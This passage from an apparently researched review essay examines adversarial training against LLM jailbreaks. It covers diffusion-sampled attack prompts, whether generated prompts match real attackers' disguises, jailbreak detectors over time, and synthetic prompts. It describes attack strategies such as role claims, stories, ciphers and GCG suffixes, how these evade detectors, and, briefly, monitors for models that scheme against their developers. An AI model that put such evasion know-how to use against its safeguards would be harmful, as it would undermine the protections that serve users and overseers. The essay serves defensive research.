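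*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing variety alone, although it trains monitors, which are models that detect unsafe behaviour in other models. It compares two setups that cover the same kinds of failure, one of which trains a single monitor on more diverse data. The more diverse data consistently helped monitors detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. On some other test sets, it made no difference or made the monitors worse. Monitoring is a different task from refusing, but the result is a reason not to assume that more variety always helps.

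### Testing variety on its own

None of these experiments varies the diversity of harmful prompts while holding their number and effectiveness constant. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem with training responses. It compares a model trained on 1,000 different answers with models trained on one refusal or 154 different refusals. The paper notes that any difference could come from how varied the responses were rather than whether they were refusals, and that a conclusive test would need equally varied refusals.

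A comparable test for prompts could use several training sets of 1,600. With the secret lemon cake recipe as the example behaviour, they might contain:

- sixteen light rewordings of one story about a baker, and the same for 99 other behaviours
- sixteen very different stories for each of the hundred behaviours
- sixteen strategies for each behaviour, such as a story, a claim to be the new baker and a question about the past
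- four strategies for each of 400 behaviours

Comparing the first two sets would show the effect of wording, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of strategy. The last set covers more topics but fewer strategies. Every model would need to be trained with the same number of updates and the same refusals.

Matching effectiveness is harder because the researchers would have to try each prompt many times on the original model and choose prompts so that every set had the same range of success rates. Otherwise, if the light rewordings worked 60% of the time and the varied strategies 30%, the better training signal from the rewordings could hide the benefit of variety. The match would hold only at the start of training, because a model that learns to refuse one story will probably soon refuse its light rewordings too, while some of the other strategies still work. The researchers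 shouldn't correct for this difference, since it is one way variety could help.

The test attacks should be human-written jailbreaks and prompts from generators that supplied none of the training prompts. The models should be compared at the same level of compliance with harmless requests, as Hu and colleagues did for their best and worst prompts. A hundred test behaviours would be too few to detect a moderate effect, since ASRs of 30% and 20% would differ by only about 1.6 standard errors. Several hundred behaviours and repeated training runs would give a clearer answer. Most of the materials already exist, since DAT's code is public and the WildTeaming researchers have collected thousands of tactics.

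## Whether generated prompts resemble those of real attackers

A model could learn to refuse every harmful prompt that a generator writes and still answer those that attackers send. For example, a model might be trained to keep a tomato soup recipe secret. If the generator mostly writes plain questions about the soup, while attackers mostly pretend to be the new cook, training on more varied questions will do little to protect the recipe. This difference between the prompts used in training and those the model receives in use is called a distribution mismatch. Hu and colleagues try to reduce it by sampling prompts that resemble natural text, but they don't examine how closely attackers' prompts do.

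### Natural text, generated prompts and attacks

Each harmful response $y$ has three distributions of prompts. The first, $q(x \mid y)$, covers the prompts that come before the response in natural text. The second, $p(x \mid y)$, is the generator's distribution, which developers hope will match $q$. The third, $a(x \mid y)$, covers the prompts attackers write when they want the response and expect a refusal. Here are some invented figures for the soup recipe.

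| Kind of prompt | Natural text | Generator | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 55% | 45% | 15% |
| Heading or earlier paragraph | 35% | 45% | 5% |
| Claim to be the new cook, or a story | 10% | 10% | 80% |

If each kind of prompt has the same mix of wordings in all three columns, the total variation distance between the generator and natural text is 0.1, because a tenth of the generator's prompts would have to change from headings to plain questions for the two to match. The distance from attackers to each of the other two is 0.7.

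Suppose also that training on the generated prompts teaches the model to refuse plain questions and headings, but not claims or stories. If a refusal has a loss of $-1$ and a harmful answer a loss of 1, the average loss is $-0.8$ on the generator's prompts and 0.6 on the attackers', but the developer would see only the first average.

Hu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this gap. It limits the difference in risk between generated prompts and natural text to $2M\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean distance between $p$ and $q$. Let $d$ be the mean distance between $q$ and $a$ over the same harmful responses. By the triangle inequality, for each response,

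$$\mathrm{TV}(p, a) \le \mathrm{TV}(p, q) + \mathrm{TV}(q, a).$$

Averaging over responses and repeating the last step of the theorem's proof, with $a$ in place of $q$, gives

$$|\mathcal{R}_{att}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}_{diff}(\theta)| \le 2M(\varepsilon + d),$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{att}$ is the worst-case loss averaged over attackers' prompts. This extension is not in Hu and colleagues' paper. It also assumes that attackers want the same harmful responses, in the same proportions, as the theorem does.

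With $M = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 0.7$, the limit is 1.6, while two averages between $-1$ and 1 can differ by at most 2. Even with a perfect model of natural text, where $\varepsilon = 0$, the limit would be 1.4. The triangle inequality also implies that the mean distance between generated prompts and attacks is at least $d - \varepsilon$, or 0.6 here. If attackers don't write natural text, a generator that closely imitates natural text can't also imitate attackers. A less faithful generator might even do better if its errors happened to make the attackers' wordings more likely.

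Training may still succeed when the distance between generated and real prompts is large, because a model trained only on harmful questions may also learn to refuse harmful requests framed as stories. The bound describes the worst case, so measuring how much protection carries over requires testing the model on prompts written by other people.

### DAT's advantage attack by attack

The best available test is to compare DAT with CAT, which perturbs ordinary prompts in the same way. The table shows DAT's ASR minus CAT's, in percentage points, in Hu and colleagues' main results.

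| Attack | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | +4 | −4 |
| PAIR | −5 | −14 |
| Best-of-N | 0 | −9 |
| Direct | +2 | +1 |
| Inpainting | −56 | −78 |

Most of DAT's advantage over CAT is against Inpainting, which is also the source of DAT's prompts. Averaged over the other four attacks, CAT is better by a quarter of a point on Llama-3, while DAT is better by 6.5 points on Qwen2.5.

The Qwen2.5 result deserves some weight. Of the four attacks, PAIR is the closest to what a person might do, because it rewrites prompts in new words. Its ASR fell from 14% with CAT to zero with DAT, a difference of about four standard errors. But DAT's extra search steps may account for some of that difference, and nobody knows whether DAT would still outperform CAT against Akhondzadeh and colleagues' stronger version of PAIR.

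Training on diffusion-sampled prompts without perturbations lowered PAIR's ASR on Llama-3 from 30% to 13%, as much as CAT did, so the model seems to learn something from these prompts about rewordings that LLaDA didn't write. But Hu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the original prompts without perturbations, and ordinary refusal training of the same length might have had a similar effect.

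There are two good replies to the objection that DAT was tested on the same kind of prompt it was trained on. First, the test used different behaviours from the training, so the model had to refuse generated prompts for requests it hadn't seen in training. Second, inpainting had succeeded on at least 75% of behaviours against every earlier defence in the comparison. Defending against such an effective attack is worthwhile even if few attackers have used it yet, because anyone with the generator could.

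Lüdke and colleagues write in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* that DAT also improves robustness against a variety of unseen attacks. This is true compared with the original models, but only the Qwen2.5 results support it when DAT is compared with CAT.

The held-out behaviours change what the prompts ask for, but LLaDA still writes the prompts. Testing on past-tense or translated requests, which Hu and colleagues did not do, would be more informative. The past-tense test would be easy to add, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion built theirs from the same hundred JailbreakBench requests.

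### Perplexity and transfer

The most direct evidence that diffusion-sampled prompts look natural is their perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. The strings of odd tokens that GCG appends tend to have higher perplexity than ordinary sentences, so some defences block prompts with high perplexity.

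Lüdke and colleagues found that their generated prompts had about the same perplexity as ordinary prompts from UltraChat, human-written prompts from Dolly, and plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench. A perplexity filter would therefore probably let most of the generated prompts through. The result also supports the claim that the prompts are closer to natural text than GCG's strings are.

But none of the three comparison sets consists of recorded jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show that the prompts resemble attacks. Perplexity also reduces a whole text to one number, so a plain question about soup and a story about a grandmother's recipe could both score 20 with almost no words in common. The sampler also favors confident predictions, which would tend to lower the perplexity of the text it generates.

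The other main argument for a resemblance is that the generated prompts work on many models, including GPT-5, so real attackers might find the same weaknesses. But they could equally find others, and a prompt that works on every model may still be one that nobody would think of writing.

Researchers don't routinely check whether generated prompts resemble those of real attackers. In their survey of adversarial diffusion, Alotaibi and Ahmed compare attacks on five criteria: success rate, transfer, number of queries, perplexity, and ability to evade defences. An attack could do well on all five without resembling anything real attackers have sent.

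### Reasons to expect a mismatch

A generator that learns from web text can only reflect what that text contains, and developers often filter harmful pages out of pretraining data. A model trained on filtered text would seldom have seen a harmful response, let alone the prompt before it. It would have to work from harmless documents with a similar form, such as recipes and school exercises. Inpainting's high success rates show that this can produce prompts that work, but not that it produces the prompts an attacker would choose.

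The generator's training data may include jailbreaks from public websites, but these usually appear without a response. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) sorted jailbreaks that other researchers had gathered from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and found 866 reusable disguises with no harmful request filled in and only 72 with one. If disguises and responses seldom appear together, the model has little chance to learn that a disguise leads to a response.

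Length is a simpler difference. Lüdke and colleagues gave every generated prompt the same length, a few dozen words at most, and sent it as a single message. Popular jailbreaks can run to several paragraphs, and some of those that Piet and colleagues collected nearly filled Mistral 7B's entire input. If 40% of attackers' prompts were longer than anything the generator can write, the total variation distance would be at least 0.4, however good the short prompts were. A developer could ask for longer samples, but Lüdke and colleagues found that these raised the ASR only slightly, so a developer who cares only about the ASR has little reason to do so. Generating attacks that unfold over several messages would need a different setup.

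Experts also use methods that rarely occur in natural text. In one 2026 collection, 19 of 28 expert attacks used ciphers, which disguise a request as coded text. A model trained on ordinary documents is unlikely to write a coded request before an uncoded response. However, the collection is too small to show how common ciphers are in general, and experts may not be typical attackers.

The size of the mismatch depends on who counts as an attacker. Piet and colleagues took about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, a log of real conversations, and read the roughly 1,200 that drew answers flagged as toxic. Only 54 were reusable jailbreaks. The others included false alarms and undisguised harmful requests. LLaDA's prompts probably resemble those of someone who types a harmful question without planning an attack, but not those of someone who has studied the target model's refusals.

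### Ten months of jailbreaks

Attackers' prompts also change over time. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They used them to test detectors, separate models that flag jailbreaks before they reach the assistant.

Piet and colleagues describe the collection as real user interactions, which is accurate mainly for the harmless prompts, taken from WildChat. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated. They were built from 76 reusable templates found in archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, the researchers drew ten samples from these templates, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, and attached a different harmful request to each sample. The other 900 jailbreaks came from the forums and sharing sites and were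 checked by hand.

The detector was a three-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on the first month of data. With its threshold set to flag one in a thousand harmless prompts, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period it caught 95.8%, though results varied noticeably between training runs.

Retraining the detector on each week's prompts restored almost all of its lost performance. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks when people labelled the prompts, and did equally well when it learned from its own labels. New jailbreaks were similar enough to old ones that the detector usually recognised them, and each round of training prepared it for the next.

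Self-labelling worked only when the detector started with enough labelled data. Detectors that began with a week of labelled data instead of a month couldn't keep false alarms down to one in a thousand. At three in a thousand, they caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly on their own labels, compared with 99.8% when retrained on human labels. With monthly retraining on their own labels, they caught 95.6%, hardly better than the 95.5% caught by a detector that was never retrained.

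The slow decline partly reflects how Piet and colleagues built the collection. The 76 disguises appear about forty times each on average, so a new one soon becomes familiar. They also removed 1,036 role-play prompts written for a single purpose, which may be the most varied kind of jailbreak, and assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. Real prompts could change much faster, and the collection doesn't cover jailbreaks since 2023.

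A new type of attack reduced detection far more than nine months of change did. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on GCG and AutoDAN, which are both absent from the collection. It caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts, even though it caught nearly all the human-written jailbreaks.

An assistant trained to refuse differs from a detector because it can also recognise the harmful request inside the disguise. But the result is still a reason for caution about DAT's evidence, because a model can perform excellently on one source of prompts, even with new requests, and fail almost completely on another.

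Piet and colleagues' second detector tests what a prompt does rather than how it is worded. When an answer appears harmful, the detector separates the disguise from the request and tries the disguise with ten other harmful requests. For example, if the claim to be the new cook produced the soup recipe, the detector would try the same claim with other recipes, such as the lemon cake and the bread. A disguise that works for at least five kinds of harm counts as a jailbreak.

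This method caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. It caught 95.9% of the human-written jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It is less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar attacks, and it can't act until an attack has worked at least once. But it could supply refusal training with disguises that people have actually used, which a diffusion model can't. A developer could also put harmless requests in the same disguises, as the WildTeaming researchers did, to limit over-refusal.

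### Synthesizing prompts to fill the gap

If developers wait to see attacks before training a model against them, some attacks will succeed. Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, try to generate attack prompts in advance with a method called IMAGINE. They argue that safety datasets and real jailbreaks occupy different regions of embedding space, and that synthetic prompts can fill the space between them.

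They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 600 pairs, each consisting of a plain harmful request and a version that hides its purpose in an innocent setting. They then trained six variants of this model one after another. Each had to write prompts unlike those of the variants before it. For a new prompt with embedding $z_j$, the relevant part of the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \ne j} \lVert z_j - z_k \rVert^2 \; - \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert z_j - z_k^{old} \rVert^2,$$

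where $z_k$ are the other new prompts and $z_k^{old}$ are prompts from an earlier variant. The loss falls when the new prompts lie close to one another and far from the old ones.

Suppose embeddings were single numbers and the old prompts lay at 0 and 1. If the new prompts lay at 1 and 2, the loss for the one at 1 would be $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If they lay at 3 and 4, the loss for the one at 3 would be $1 - 6.5 = -5.5$. Moving away from the old prompts always lowers this loss, and moving far enough would produce nonsense. Two other terms therefore keep the new prompts on the original topic and closer to harmful requests than to harmless ones.

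No term in this objective refers to real jailbreaks. The first stage learns from pairs produced by an automated attack method and by another language model's rewrites, and the second stage makes the resulting prompts more diverse. Experiments are needed to show whether this added diversity makes the prompts more like those of real attackers.

Liu and colleagues' evidence that synthetic prompts resemble those of real attackers is a set of t-SNE plots, in which the synthetic prompts lie closer to jailbreaks than the existing safety data do. t-SNE reduces embeddings with thousands of dimensions to two while trying to keep neighbours together. It can distort the distances between groups, and Liu and colleagues don't give a measurement in the original space.

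The training results are more informative. Liu and colleagues trained three models on preference data from several sources, using 3,000 examples from each, and attacked them with five automated methods. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for GPTFuzzer and for ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task. PKU-SafeRLHF is an existing safety dataset.

| Model and attack | Original | IMAGINE alone | PKU-SafeRLHF alone | With simple rewrites | With IMAGINE |
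|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPTFuzzer | 100% | 90% | 90% | 92% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ReNeLLM | 100% | 92% | 100% | 86% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, GPTFuzzer | 76% | 4% | 28% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, ReNeLLM | 100% | 78% | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, GPTFuzzer | 40% | 4% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, ReNeLLM | 100% | 68% | 98% | 100% | 34% |

IMAGINE works best as a supplement. On Qwen2.5, it reduced GPTFuzzer's attack success rate from 90% to zero when added to PKU-SafeRLHF, while the same number of simple rewrites made no difference. This suggests that the kind of prompt matters, not just the number. Strangely, neither dataset had much effect on its own, which Liu and colleagues don't explain. On Llama-3.2, simple rewrites did as well as IMAGINE against GPTFuzzer.

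Liu and colleagues state that IMAGINE outperforms the other datasets on all models and attacks, but their results contradict this. On Llama-3.1, ReNeLLM's attack success rate was 78% after training on IMAGINE alone, compared with 24% to 30% for the three existing safety datasets. ReNeLLM hides requests inside innocent-looking tasks, much as IMAGINE's prompts do, but this similarity doesn't guarantee that training on one protects against the other.

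There are other reasons for caution. The synthetic prompts drew harmful answers from the original models only 8% to 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues present this as reassurance that IMAGINE is a poor attack tool, but it also means the prompts differ from successful jailbreaks. They checked the trained models for side effects with MMLU, which doesn't measure whether the models refuse more harmless requests. In the ablations of the loss terms, two combinations have identical figures in all six columns, which looks like a copying error.

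Prompts sampled from the diffusion model LLaDA resemble natural text, but real attackers' prompts may not. IMAGINE instead generates prompts unlike the ones it already has, but it doesn't use recorded attacks as a guide, so its new prompts may differ from existing ones in ways that real attacks don't.

### Attackers who adapt

Training changes what attackers send. People stop using prompts that a model refuses and keep those that still work, so $a(x \mid y)$ depends on the model. Let $r_\theta(x)$ be a prompt's success rate against a model with weights $\theta$. An attacker who begins with $a$ and repeats prompts in proportion to their success ends up with

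$$a_\theta(x \mid y) \propto a(x \mid y)\, r_\theta(x).$$

Suppose 90% of the people who want the soup recipe ask plainly and 10% claim to be the new cook. After training, the plain question works 1% of the time and the claim 50%. The average success rate is 5.9%, which looks safe. But claims make up 85% of the successful attempts, so a new mixture with the same proportions as those successes has an average success rate of about 43%, even though the model hasn't changed.

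A developer who measured the distance $d$ before release would therefore have to measure it again afterwards. Imitating past attacks more closely doesn't remove this problem, and there is no particular reason to expect natural text to change as attackers' prompts do.

Attackers can also tune the diffusion generator against its target, which makes it more effective than the untuned sampler, but neither Hu and colleagues nor Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested DAT against a tuned generator. If the tuned generator's prompts were still close to LLaDA's usual output, DAT might resist them well. If tuning made the prompts very different from that output, the low Inpainting ASR would be a poor guide to how well DAT resists them.

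One possible response is to repeat the adversarial training cycle, as CHASE does. For DAT, sampling from the same generator again would at least find any of its prompts that still work, but not disguises that the generator never produces.

### Testing for a mismatch

A developer can test for a mismatch by training a classifier to tell generated prompts from recorded attacks. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier guesses whichever source is more likely to have produced the prompt, and its accuracy is

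$$\frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}(p, a)}{2}.$$

In the soup example, the best classifier would label claims and stories "attacker" and everything else "generator". It would correctly label 90% of the generated prompts and 80% of the attacks, or 85% overall, which corresponds to a distance of 0.7. A real classifier may be less accurate than the best one, so if its accuracy on new prompts is $c$, the distance is at least $2c - 1$, apart from sampling error. With a thousand test prompts and an accuracy of 85%, the estimated lower limit has a standard error of about 0.02.

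The test can reveal a mismatch but can't rule one out, because an accuracy of 50% may mean either that the prompts are alike or that the classifier is too weak to tell them apart. High accuracy can also mislead, because the classifier might rely on an unimportant difference, such as generated prompts that break off mid-sentence. The real and generated prompts should cover the same harmful requests, or the classifier could sort them by topic. Running the same test on two collections of real attacks, such as jailbreaks from two forums, would provide a baseline. If the classifier separated those with 80% accuracy, an accuracy of 85% on LLaDA's prompts would be much less worrying.

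The developer should run this test on the prompts that remain after filtering, since those are the ones in the training set. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Lüdke and colleagues report such a comparison, although public collections of jailbreaks would make it fairly easy.

Testing on held-out attack families, unrelated to any source of the training prompts, shows more directly whether a mismatch matters. Each family should group similar tactics, because two attacks with different names may do much the same thing. For DAT, suitable tests would include hand-written jailbreaks, translated requests, ciphers and conversations over several messages. Evaluators should report results separately for each family. A model that resists every attack from nine families but none from a tenth has an average ASR of 10%, but attackers would soon switch to the tenth.

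Splitting the data by date comes closest to the situation a developer faces. The training set contains only prompts from before a certain day, and the test set contains jailbreaks that first appeared later. Each jailbreak must be dated by its first appearance. Otherwise a popular one could occur in both sets with different requests attached, and the test would mostly measure memorization. Piet and colleagues' collection contains many such repeats, so simply cutting it in the middle would make a defence look better than it is.

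The generator's training data must also end before the cut-off. LLaDA dates from 2025, so its training data may include jailbreaks that people posted in 2023. Piet and colleagues' collection therefore can't provide a clean test of whether LLaDA can generate new kinds of attack before people use them. A clean test would need attacks recorded after LLaDA's training data ended. The companies that run assistants have such attacks in their logs, but privacy rules keep most outside researchers from seeing them.
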